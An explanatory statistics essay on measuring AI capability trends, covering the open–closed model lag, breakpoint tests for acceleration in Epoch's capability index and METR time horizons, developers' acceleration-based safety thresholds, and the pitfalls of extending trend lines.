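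Suppose the best closed models follow the line a_c + bt and the best open-weight models follow a_o + bt, with the same slope. The vertical gap is G = a_c − a_o. The lag L is how far back one has to go along the closed line to find the height that open models have reached today:

a_c + b(t − L) = a_o + bt, so L = G / b.

If the slopes differ, open models' lag behind closed ones on a given date is the vertical gap between the two trend lines divided by the closed slope, b_c. The lag grows by 1 − b_o/b_c months every month, where b_o is the open slope. With slopes of 14 points a year for closed models and 12 for open ones, the lag would grow by 1.7 months a year.

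In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11). Dividing 8 points by the slope of 14.2 points a year calculated earlier for reasoning models gives a lag of 6.8 months, well over the reported four.

Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch defines catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. These lags averaged four months. The open model counted as having caught up with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of Epoch's recalculations of the index on resampled scores. When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months, which is much closer to 6.8.

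The 5% rule counts an open model as caught up unless the older leader is significantly better, so the measured lag depends on how precise the scores are. If Epoch added more benchmarks and its intervals narrowed, older leaders would become significantly better than today's open models, and the lag would lengthen even though no model had changed. The strict rule ignores uncertainty, so a negligible difference in scores can decide the result. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 7 April 2026 with a score of 149.94. GPT-5, released eight months earlier, has 150.00. By the strict rule, GLM-5.1 had not caught up with GPT-5 because it scored 0.06 points lower, although both scores are uncertain by several points.

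Epoch AI had earlier estimated that open models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points, from January 2023 to October 2025. The later estimate is higher on both measures, but 7 points is at the edge of its interval and it covers only five months, so the two estimates are weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

The lag between open and closed models depends on how it is defined. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, from Artificial Analysis, and measures each model once, on the day of its release. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, when the best closed model already scored 60. An open model is most competitive on its release day, but Epoch's daily average also counts the weeks afterwards, when closed developers release new models.

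The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Closed models may also be further ahead than the ECI suggests. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones, and that the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

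## Deciding whether the slope has changed

To test whether progress has sped up, analysts compare the slope before some date with the slope after it. They have to choose that date themselves, whereas when they compare categories of models, they usually know beforehand which category each model belongs to. With only a dozen or so record scores, the choice of date can determine whether they find a speedup.

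### One line or two

The simplest way to describe a change of pace is a line that bends once, at a breakpoint τ:

y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − τ).

The last term is zero before τ, so the slope is b before τ and b + c after it. The two pieces meet at τ, so the line can bend there but can't jump. For any given τ, ordinary least squares finds a, b and c. To find τ, one refits the line with τ set to each of many dates and keeps the date with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), the same quantity, Σeᵢ², used in the original fit.

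The bent line never fits worse than the straight one, because setting c to zero makes it straight. AIC, which Krakauer used to compare lines with S-curves, allows for this by adding 2 points per parameter. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, adds ln n points instead:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

With eight or more observations, ln n is above 2, so BIC is stricter than AIC. For least-squares fits, −2 ln L equals n · ln(RSS/n) plus a constant that is the same for both lines, so both criteria can be calculated from the RSS.

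### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI ran this search on ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It relaxed its usual rules to include models from before 2023, giving 149 models, 17 of which set records. It then tried 5,000 breakpoints, excluding the earliest and latest tenth of the dates, and the best was 8 April 2024. Refitting both lines to Epoch's table gave the single line's slope and RSS, and the bent line's RSS, shown below.

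| | One line | Line with a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (ECI points a year) | 10.9 | 8.3, then 15.5 |
| RSS | 237 | 138 |
| Parameters | 2 | 4 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The later slope is 1.85 times the earlier one, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration in its headline. An AIC difference of 5.2 means the data support the bent line about 13.5 times as strongly as the straight one. Epoch calculates a ratio of 5.7 using BIC.

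Seventeen points is a small sample for a model with this many parameters, though. The small-sample correction that reversed Krakauer's result for GPQA Diamond cuts the bent line's lead here from 5.2 to 1.6, which leaves it with only about twice as much support as the straight line.

Epoch also resampled the records 2,000 times with replacement. The bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the resampled datasets and the lower BIC in about 80%. This method somewhat favors the bent line, because duplicates leave fewer distinct points to fit while the penalty per parameter stays the same.

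The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval runs from a factor of 1.3 to 3.1, with the early slope between 6 and 11 points a year and the late one between 13 and 18. The early slope depends heavily on four models released between December 2021 and March 2022, and their scores are poorly known. GPT-3.5, the best of them, scores 118.6, with an interval from 104 to 122. For Gopher, the oldest, the interval runs from 82 to 110. Three of the four intervals extend much further below the estimate than above it. If all four models were 5 points weaker than estimated, the early slope would be 10.6 points a year instead of 8.3, and the speed-up would be 1.4 instead of 1.85. Epoch warns about these wide intervals, but says its conclusions don't change substantially without the pre-2023 models.

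The date of the acceleration, like its size, is uncertain, with an interval running from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but the first of those came out on 12 September 2024, more than three weeks after the interval ends. The fit may place the change too early because the two pieces of the line have to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump in scores as well as a steeper slope, a line that can't jump would have to steepen early to reach the higher scores. Alternatively, progress may have sped up before reasoning models arrived.

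### Testing a date picked from the data

Suppose someone had named 8 April 2024 in advance, without seeing the scores. The usual test would then compare the drop in RSS with the scatter that remains:

F = (RSS₁ − RSS₂) / (RSS₂ / (n − 3)) = (237 − 138) / (138 / 14) ≈ 10.

Here RSS₁ is the residual sum of squares for the straight line, and RSS₂ is the same for the bent line, which has three coefficients once the date of the bend is fixed. If the true slope had never changed, F would exceed 4.6 only 5% of the time and 10 less than 1% of the time, so an F above 10 would be strong evidence that the slope changed.

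But Epoch didn't choose the date in advance. It searched for the date with the lowest RSS, which is also the date with the highest F. Even if the trend is steady, random scatter will make some stretch of the points look flat and the next look steep, and a search will find the place where the contrast is greatest. Comparing that F with 4.6, which is the threshold for a date chosen in advance, therefore overstates the evidence that the slope changed.

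The idea of testing at the most favourable date goes back to Quandt in 1960, according to the review *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018). Ordinary test theory can't determine how large the result has to be to count as evidence of a break, because if the slope never changed, there is no true break date to estimate. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how the largest statistic behaves in large samples when nothing has changed, and tabulated the values it has to exceed. These values are higher than for a known date, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, reviews these tests and methods for estimating when a break happened, using US labour productivity as the example.

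For Epoch's 17 records, searching for the breakpoint date raises the 5% cut-off for F from 4.6 to about 9.3, so the observed value of 10 is only just above it. If the trend were steady, the probability of an F at least this large would be about 4% with the search, compared with under 1% for a date fixed in advance. These figures come from an approximate calculation that uses the records' actual release dates and the range of breakpoints Epoch tried, and assumes independent, normally distributed errors.

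Even that may be generous, because O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's cut-offs work poorly when the explanatory variable is highly persistent or when some errors are much larger than others. Both conditions apply here, since time is highly persistent and the errors in Epoch's early scores are several times those in its recent ones. The calculation above accounts for the first problem by using the actual dates, but it doesn't account for the second.

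A high F also doesn't establish that the slope changed suddenly, since a trend that steepened gradually over four years would produce one too. Epoch says it did not compare its bent line with smooth exponential growth and left that for later.

### Eight curves on four metrics

The later analysis was *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, in April 2026. Epoch AI looked at the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML. It tried eight curves on each:

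| Curve | Equation | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant pace |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | possible jump and change of slope |
| Piecewise line | a line with one bend or none, chosen by BIC | possible change of slope |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c · ln t) | very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | steady acceleration |
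| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | acceleration, depending on p |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | growth by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | infinite score at date t₀ |

Because METR's series is already on a log scale, the exponential curve there means that the doublings themselves come faster and faster.

Epoch prepared the data in four ways to see whether the result depended on which models it counted. One version used only models that set a record on release. Another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two used the best available score on every day, either held flat between records or rising in a straight line from one record to the next. The last version avoids mistaking frequent releases for fast progress.

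Epoch compared the curves by how well they predicted scores they hadn't been fitted to, rather than by how closely they matched all the data. For the ECI, it fitted every curve to the models up to June 2024 and measured how far each one missed the later scores. It then added one observation at a time and repeated the test until it ran out of data. A curve with too many parameters tends to do badly in this test because it fits the scatter in the early points, which makes its predictions worse. The main measure was the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch had chosen the six-month period in advance from five options.

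The winning curve might still rank first only because of a single AI model's score. Epoch therefore dropped one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily series, and checked whether the ranking changed. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best-performing curves. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

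Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four metrics, and fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each metric, so Epoch could not say precisely how fast progress is now. The broad conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data.

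The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers' recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on work under such constraints. The data may also be too thin to reveal a break, since they include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the slope stayed the same.

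This study is better evidence of a speed-up than the search for a single bend, because its dividing line comes from a known change in how developers build models rather than from the scores, and its method penalises curves that fit the past too closely. However, the dividing line wasn't entirely independent of the scores. By April 2026, Epoch had already reported the 2024 bend, and anyone following AI had seen scores jump when reasoning models appeared. The people who chose the curves therefore already knew about the later data, even though the curves weren't fitted to it.

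The three metrics also aren't independent confirmations, because all of them lean towards programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on both subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

### Fourteen points a year against six

In September 2026, Epoch AI repeated the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models with newer ECI data. Reasoning models had a slope of 14 points a year, from the line fitted earlier to 13 records, and non-reasoning models had a slope of 6. Refitting the ten non-reasoning records gives 6.4 points a year with a standard error of 1.2. In the z test for two slopes, the difference of 7.8 points a year is almost six times its standard error.

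However, the slope of 6.4 depends heavily on GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 with a score of 126.19. No model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.51 almost a year later. The non-reasoning record then climbed quickly, reaching 137.63 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A line through the nine non-reasoning records from Claude 3 Opus onwards has a slope of 10.8 points a year. With reasoning models the slope is about 14, a speed-up of about 1.3 times, compared with 2.2 times when GPT-4 is included.

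Excluding GPT-4 is no more neutral than including it, because the quiet year did happen. But "six points a year" describes neither the quiet year nor the year after it. The rise during 2024 also fits Epoch's first analysis, which put the bend in April, before any reasoning model was available. The size of the contrast also depends on the accuracy of GPT-4's score, whose 90% interval extends down to 120.78. If the score were that low, the slope of all ten non-reasoning records would be 8.8 points a year.

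### Starting in 2019, 2023 or 2024

An analyst can find a speed-up without fitting a breakpoint, by starting the line later. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for three starting dates. The last column converts its results for the new suite to yearly growth.

| Start of the line | Doubling time, old suite (95% interval) | Doubling time, new suite (95% interval) | Growth per year, new suite |
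|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

An article could give any of the three figures for the new suite as "the rate at which AI time horizons are growing", yet they differ almost fivefold in yearly growth. Each is correct for its own period. If horizons had grown at a constant rate, the three lines would have about the same slope, apart from noise, so the pattern suggests acceleration. But this isn't a clean test, because the three periods overlap, and all of them include the models since 2024. A proper test would compare the slope up to 2024 with the slope after it, and would allow for the possibility that someone picked 2024 because the points looked steeper from there.

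Shorter periods also give much less precise slopes. If models come out at regular intervals and the scatter around the trend stays the same, a line through the second half of the series has a standard error 2.8 times as large as a line through the whole. An analyst who thinks the pace has changed has good reason to drop the old data, but one or two models can then change the slope a lot. METR gives no confidence interval for either of its lines since 2024.

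The tasks made a difference too. Switching to the new suite cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which is 26% more doublings a year. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, and lowering early points while raising late ones makes a line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and regards the new suite as an improvement overall. The two lines don't use exactly the same models, so the tasks may not explain the whole change, but revising a test can easily make the trend look a quarter faster.

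### Has progress sped up again since GPT-5?

The 13 reasoning-model records can be split in the same way, and GPT-5, from August 2025, is a natural place to divide them. The six records up to and including GPT-5 have a slope of 14.0 points a year (standard error 1.5), and the seven after it have a slope of 18.3 (standard error 1.3). The difference is 4.3 points a year, with a standard error of 2.0.

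That is a speed-up of 31%, with a z value of 2.1. With so few models, the cut-off should be 2.26, from the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, so the difference falls a little short of significance even if we treat the date as fixed in advance. AIC is lower for the two separate lines, but AIC with the small-sample correction is lower for the single line.

Moving GPT-5 into the later group considerably weakens the case that the slope has changed. The slopes are then 14.4 and 16.7, and the difference of 2.2 is smaller than its standard error of 2.5. GPT-5 scored high for a model at the start of the later period, so including it there raises the left end of the later line and makes the line flatter.

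On the day GPT-5 Pro came out, the earlier of the two separate lines is at 152.6 and the later one is at 150.9. Together they imply that the frontier dropped by 1.7 points, which is impossible. The later line is steeper partly because GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.29 points, which gives that line a low starting point. Making the lines meet on GPT-5's release date, as Epoch did in its first analysis, gives slopes of 12.6 and 15.6, a difference of 3.0 with a standard error of 2.4.

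The best guess from these data is that progress at the reasoning-model frontier has sped up modestly since the summer of 2025, but 13 records are too few to rule out a constant pace.

### A change of slope as a safety trigger

Some AI developers have promised to take extra precautions if AI starts to speed up its own development, and they define this partly by the pace of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three such commitments. Anthropic's April 2026 policy refers to a doubling of the rate of progress that plausibly comes substantially from automating research. OpenAI's refers to a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number.

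Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum of progress at five times the trend rate for at least three months. They derive it by comparing how much extra progress each rule implies. Twice the trend rate for 12 months produces 24 months' worth of normal progress, or 12 months extra. Five times the trend rate for three months produces 15 months' worth, which is also 12 months extra. So if "several months" means three, Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules require the same gain over the trend.

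The test compares a company's newest record-setting model with an earlier one released at least three months before:

r = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ) / (tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ), with a trigger at r / r₀ ≥ 5.

C is a capability score such as the ECI, and k is how many of the company's own records one has to go back to cover three months. The baseline slope r₀ comes from a fixed period. If it were refitted after every release, a steady acceleration would raise it along with the current rate, and the ratio might never reach 5 however fast progress became.

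Fixing the baseline period still requires choosing one. Anterola and colleagues consider 2018 to 2024 and 2024 alone, and note that 2024 alone will give a steeper baseline if progress had already sped up. The choice could matter a lot. Five times the early slope of Epoch's bent line is 42 points a year, and five times its late slope is 77.

Their worked example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so the score rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, measured from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below 5. Comparing Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days before it, gives a ratio of 3.29.

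The proposed rule is stricter than the reasoning behind it whenever the gap between models is longer than three months. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of 175 to reach a fivefold rate over 134 days, but only about 167 to deliver a year's worth of extra progress. It fell short of both. A model scoring 170 would not have triggered the proposed rule, even though it would have delivered the year of extra progress common to the companies' rules.

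The ratio also uses just two scores for the current rate and two for the baseline. An error of 3 points in the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 would change the ratio by 0.5, which hardly matters for a fivefold threshold but could easily decide whether the ratio passes a twofold one. If the normal pace is 14 points a year, three months at five times that pace would put a model 14 points above the trend line, about 12 times the typical scatter around Epoch's reasoning-model trend. Three months at double the pace would put it less than 4 points above. A high threshold therefore gives few false alarms but would miss a lasting doubling of the pace.

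Anterola and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The trigger measures past progress, because developers achieved the improvement in a new model before they could use that model for research. It also doesn't identify why progress sped up, since a burst of spending on computing power would raise the rate just as automated research would. They argue that faster progress might deserve extra precautions whatever its cause.

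### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic includes a capability trend in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. The Claude Mythos Preview card lists it among the tests of autonomy, along with a staff survey and external testing. The Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 cards include the same kind of trend in their AI research sections, and in the Opus 5 card internal measures follow it. The trend is thus one piece of evidence among several rather than an automatic trigger.

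Anthropic's calculation resembles Epoch's first analysis, except that Anthropic chooses the breakpoint. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic fits a two-piece line that breaks at a particular earlier model, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 suggests that progress has sped up. Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

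*Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the card, reports that the ratio for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3. The twofold threshold in Anthropic's policy is near the bottom of that range. According to a passage from the card, quoted in a discussion that andsoitis started, the size of the bend varied significantly when Anthropic changed the data and the method. Anthropic attributes the bend to specific advances by human researchers, made without meaningful help from the AI models of the time.

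That attribution matters because Anthropic's threshold has two conditions. Progress has to be twice as fast as it would have been without significant AI contributions, and it has to be plausible that automated research is substantially responsible. The slope ratio is evidence only about the pace, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of its own research to judge the cause.

A bend that depends on the newest model can also be short-lived. Anthropic later fitted a single line to eight of its record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, was only 1 point above the line, within the normal scatter. But Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it didn't set a record and didn't change the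 slope ratio.

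## Extending lines to a common date

Charts that give each category its own trend line often extend all the lines to the same date at the right-hand edge. Otherwise each line would stop at its category's last observation, and those dates differ. In Epoch AI's data, the line for non-reasoning models ends on 27 February 2025 and the line for reasoning models on 9 June 2026. A line through record scores also stops early when recent models have not set a new record, as happened in the summer of 2026.

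Trend lines are easier to compare when they end on the same date, because readers can see the categories' ranking and the gaps between them at the right-hand edge. When the end dates differ, a category whose line stops early may look weaker than it is, because it has had less time to rise. Extending the lines to a common date avoids this, but the added part of each line shows scores that nobody has measured.

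### The same data, a longer line

The height of a fitted line at a common date T is

ŷ(T) = a + bT = ȳ + b(T − t̄).

Everything on the right-hand side except T comes from the existing observations. A later T changes the height, but not the number of observations, the slope, or the slope's standard error. For reasoning models, the evidence is 13 records and a slope of 14.2 points a year, give or take 0.6, whether the line stops in June 2026 or continues to 2030.

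Extending a line to a later date adds no evidence for the trend. Epoch's reasoning line reaches 169.95 on 1 January 2027. If an analyst entered this value in the table as a fourteenth model and refitted the line, the slope wouldn't change, because the new point lies exactly on the line. But the standard error would fall from 0.63 to 0.49, even though the analyst had no new evidence. Few people would do this in a spreadsheet, but a reader who thinks a longer line is better established makes the same mistake.

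Penn State's *Extrapolation* describes a line that failed when extended. Researchers counted bacterial colonies at urine concentrations from 0 to 5.80 ml per plate and fitted a line to the counts. At 11.60 ml, twice the highest concentration they had tested, the line gave 34.8 colonies, but they found about 15.1 when they ran the experiment.

### Who leads depends on where the chart ends

Suppose the best score in category A is 60 in June 2026 and has been rising by 2 points a month. Analysts last observed category B in December 2025, when its best score was 62 and had been rising by 1 point a month. For simplicity, each trend line passes through its category's last score.

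| Date | Line for A | Line for B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 48 | 62 (last observation) | B by 14 |
| June 2026 | 60 (last observation) | 68 | B by 8 |
| December 2026 | 72 | 74 | B by 2 |
| February 2027 | 76 | 76 | tie |
| June 2027 | 84 | 80 | A by 4 |

B is on top at the end of a chart that stops in December 2026, but A is on top if the chart runs six months longer. Both charts use the same data, with no observation of B after 2025. Whoever chooses the end date therefore also decides which line finishes on top, perhaps without noticing.

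If A's data go back far enough, no line has to be extended to show that B was 14 points ahead in December 2025 and that A was closing the gap by a point a month. The ranking in June 2026 depends on how B changed over the six months after December, which nobody observed. A would have drawn level in July 2026 if B had stayed at 62, but would never catch up if B had sped up to 2 points a month.

The date on which two lines cross is even less reliable than their heights. Setting the lines equal gives

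T = (a_B − a_A) / (b_A − b_B),

and when the slopes are similar, the denominator is small and minor errors in it matter a lot. In the example, B's slope of 1 point a month puts the crossing in February 2027. A slope of 0.75 would move it to November 2026, and a slope of 1.25 to about July 2027.

### How uncertainty grows with distance

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a new observation with a stated probability, if the model's assumptions hold. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives the standard formula, which for a model released on date T is

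ŷ(T) ± t\* · s · √( 1 + 1/n + (T − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² ).

The multiplier t\* comes from the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 represents the scatter of individual models around the line, which would remain even if the line were known perfectly. The term 1/n represents uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term represents uncertainty about its slope. An error in the slope tilts the line around the average date, so it adds no error to the estimate there and more the further T is from that date.

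For the 13 reasoning-model records, 1 January 2027 is 1.32 years after the average date. The last term is 1.32² / 3.388, or 0.51, so the square root is √(1 + 0.08 + 0.51), or 1.26. Multiplying this by s, which is 1.16 points, and by 1.80 for a 90% interval gives a margin of 2.6 points either way. The table compares the result with Epoch AI's own 90% intervals.

| Date | Height of line | Textbook 90% interval | Epoch AI's 90% interval |
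|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2025 | 151.16 | 149.0 to 153.3 | 148.5 to 154.7 |
| 9 June 2026 | 161.95 | 159.6 to 164.3 | 158.9 to 166.9 |
| 1 January 2027 | 169.95 | 167.3 to 172.6 | 166.2 to 176.4 |

Epoch AI's interval for January 2027 is almost twice as wide because it includes uncertainty in the scores. Epoch takes the 500 refitted lines it used for the slope's interval, adds the scatter of models around each line, and pools the results. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those results.

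It is also lopsided, extending 3.7 points below the line and 6.4 above, probably partly because the intervals of some individual scores are lopsided. The interval for o1-mini, at the start of the series, extends much further down than up, while the one for GPT-5.3 Codex, near the end, extends further up than down. Lower scores at the start and higher scores near the end both make the line steeper, so the resampled slopes probably tend to be too steep.

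Within each of the 500 refits, Epoch's method treats the fitted line as exact, so it omits the textbook formula's terms for uncertainty in the line's height and slope. Its interval widens over time only because the 500 lines spread apart. A rough calculation suggests that adding the missing terms would widen the January interval by only about 5%.

Epoch says its intervals are for the next model on the frontier, not the best score available on a given day. If no developer releases a record-setting model around New Year, the best score on 1 January 2027 could be below the whole interval without contradicting it. Part of the interval can also be impossible, because a new record must be higher than the current one. On 11 June 2026, two days after Claude Fable 5 set the record at 162.48, the interval ran from 158.98 to 167.00, so more than 40% of the range was too low to be a new record. Without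 a new record, the lower end would not have risen above 162.48 until 17 September.

### What both intervals leave out

Both calculations assume that the frontier follows a straight line and will stay on the same one. For 1 January 2030, more than three and a half years after the last record, the textbook formula gives 212.5 points with a 90% margin of only 5.3. That margin seems too narrow for a field that changes this fast. It grows slowly because the formula allows for error in the estimated slope but not for a change in the slope itself.

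Changes in slope can be large. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the slope of the bent line rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. A change of the same size in June 2026, in either direction, would put the line about 4 points higher or lower by the following January, well outside the textbook margin of 2.6.

Forecasters in other fields have known for decades that intervals of this kind are too narrow. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) lists four sources of uncertainty:

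1. random error
2. the estimated parameters
3. the choice of model
4. whether the process behind the past data will continue

The textbook formula for a prediction interval accounts only for random error and uncertainty in the parameters. For exponential smoothing models, a common family of forecasting models, intervals that should have contained 95% of new observations contained between 71% and 87% of them.

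The choice of model can add more uncertainty than the usual prediction interval includes. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) describes how the statistician David Draper compared ten econometric models of the oil price using data up to 1980. Their predictions for 1990 were often very different, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total variance of the predictions to uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, the only part that analysts normally report. An interval based on the total variance would be √5, or about 2.2, times as wide. Benchmark trends may be easier or harder to predict than oil prices, so this ratio doesn't show how wide the interval for the ECI should be.

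METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) extended the time-horizon trend to the date when AI could complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability. Using only data from 2024 and 2025 made that date about two and a half years earlier. METR gave this as an example of how its model might be substantially wrong.

Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend three years, to October 2028, and got an increase of 1.65 units, or about 39 ECI points. Their 95% interval for the slope, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, gives a range of 32 to 48 points. They called the extrapolation naive and noted that the trend might already have changed, a possibility the range doesn't account for.

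The scale can also shift before anyone checks the prediction. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in Epoch's analysis of data through December 2025 but 153.06 in the September 2026 table. GLM-5.1 rose from 149.94 in May to 150.85 in the same table. Revisions of almost a point are small compared with Epoch's interval for January 2027, but they are a third of the textbook margin.

When a chart extends several lines, each interval applies to only one category, but a ranking of the categories at a common date depends on all of them. Chatfield points out that when forecasters make intervals for several variables, the chance that at least one interval misses the actual value is much greater than the chance that any particular one does. With four categories and independent errors, well-calibrated 90% intervals would have a 34% chance of at least one miss.

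### Extending the non-reasoning line to June 2026

Epoch's non-reasoning line ends 15 months before the reasoning line and rises 6.4 points a year. Extending it to 9 June 2026 would give 143.73, about 18 points below the 161.95 for reasoning models.

Epoch doesn't draw this extension, for good reason. It classes every model after GPT-4.5 as reasoning, even those that answer directly, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so the non-reasoning series can't gain another point. A textbook 90% interval around the extended line in June 2026 runs from about 138 to 149.5, but under Epoch's rule no future model can be used to test it.

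The two lines can properly be compared between 12 September 2024 and 27 February 2025, when their fitted ranges overlap. The table also gives the gap when the non-reasoning line is fitted without GPT-4.

| Date | Reasoning line | Non-reasoning line | Gap | Gap without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 137.30 | 132.61 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 27 February 2025 | 143.82 | 135.55 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
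| 9 June 2026 | 161.95 | 143.73 (extension) | 18.2 | 10.9 |

More than half of the 18-point gap opens after the last non-reasoning observation, and that part comes from multiplying the difference between the slopes by 15 months. The 18-point figure is also far more sensitive to one old score than the gaps inside the overlap are. Leaving out GPT-4 changes the gap by 0.2 points in September 2024 and 1.8 points in February 2025, but by more than 7 points in June 2026.

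Comparing the two lines on a date inside both fitted ranges is legitimate even if neither category had a release that day, because each has data on that date or both before and after it. The result is still an estimate. On 27 February 2025, the best reasoning model then available, o1, had a score of 142.67, and GPT-4.5 had 137.63. The gap between the best models in each category was 5.0 points, compared with 8.3 between the lines. Readers can check this estimate against actual scores, which they can't do for the June 2026 gap.

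### Running out of tasks

A trend line can extend beyond the range of measured values as well as the range of dates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine existing benchmarks to compare time horizons in fields as different as competition mathematics, computer use and self-driving. Most of the scores came from public sources, so the coverage of models was uneven. For example, the data for SWE-bench Verified lacked o1 and o3, and the earliest model in the data for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench was Claude 3 Haiku, although the stronger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have scored much higher.

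Many of the horizons were also longer than the longest task in their benchmark or shorter than the shortest. If a benchmark's longest task takes people an hour, a horizon of three hours comes from extending the fitted success curve to tasks that the benchmark doesn't contain. A horizon can therefore be an extrapolation even when its date is well inside the fitted range.

METR dealt with this by measuring each doubling time only over the period when a smoothed trend was between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the benchmark's task lengths, or over a shorter period where the data covered less. The slopes can then be compared without extending every line to the same date. Doubling times ranged from about 3 months on mock competition mathematics to about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software.

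METR also relied on extending trend lines when it suggested that horizons might grow to days or weeks within five years, even in domains where AI could then replace people only for seconds to minutes. The evidence for those domains was thin. Visual computer use was the only one with short horizons, and METR's main list of limitations included just one benchmark for it, OSWorld. METR said it didn't know whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

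### Drawing an extension

Teaching notes from the University of Texas at Austin point out that the purpose of a study may be to predict next month or next year from recent data, and that researchers then have to do the best they can. A company setting its 2027 budget, for example, can't wait for the 2027 scores. So extending a line is mostly a problem when the extension is drawn as if it were a measurement.

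Trend lines are usually solid up to the last observation and dashed after it. In its style guide for charts, the design studio Truth & Beauty also italicizes the labels of projected values and shows uncertainty as a paler band between the upper and lower bounds. A legend or a label on the line should explain the dashes. The last observation needs its own marker and date, because the start of the dashes can be hard to see on a chart with many lines.

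Each category's label should also give the number of observations behind the line and the date of the last one, as in "Reasoning, 13 records to June 2026" and "non-reasoning, 10 records to February 2025". Readers can then see that if both lines run to January 2027, the reasoning line has no data for its last seven months and the non-reasoning line has none for almost two years.

The text around the chart should also make clear which results are projected. *Forecasts and projections*, from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, tells readers to check whether a chart separates observed data from projected data, and to look out for statements about the future written in the present or past tense. It gives "Debt has fallen" as an example of a misleading way to describe a forecast fall. In the constructed example, "B leads A in December 2026" is misleading in the same way. "B would lead A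 in December 2026 if both kept their pace" is accurate, and it states the assumption that could turn out to be wrong.

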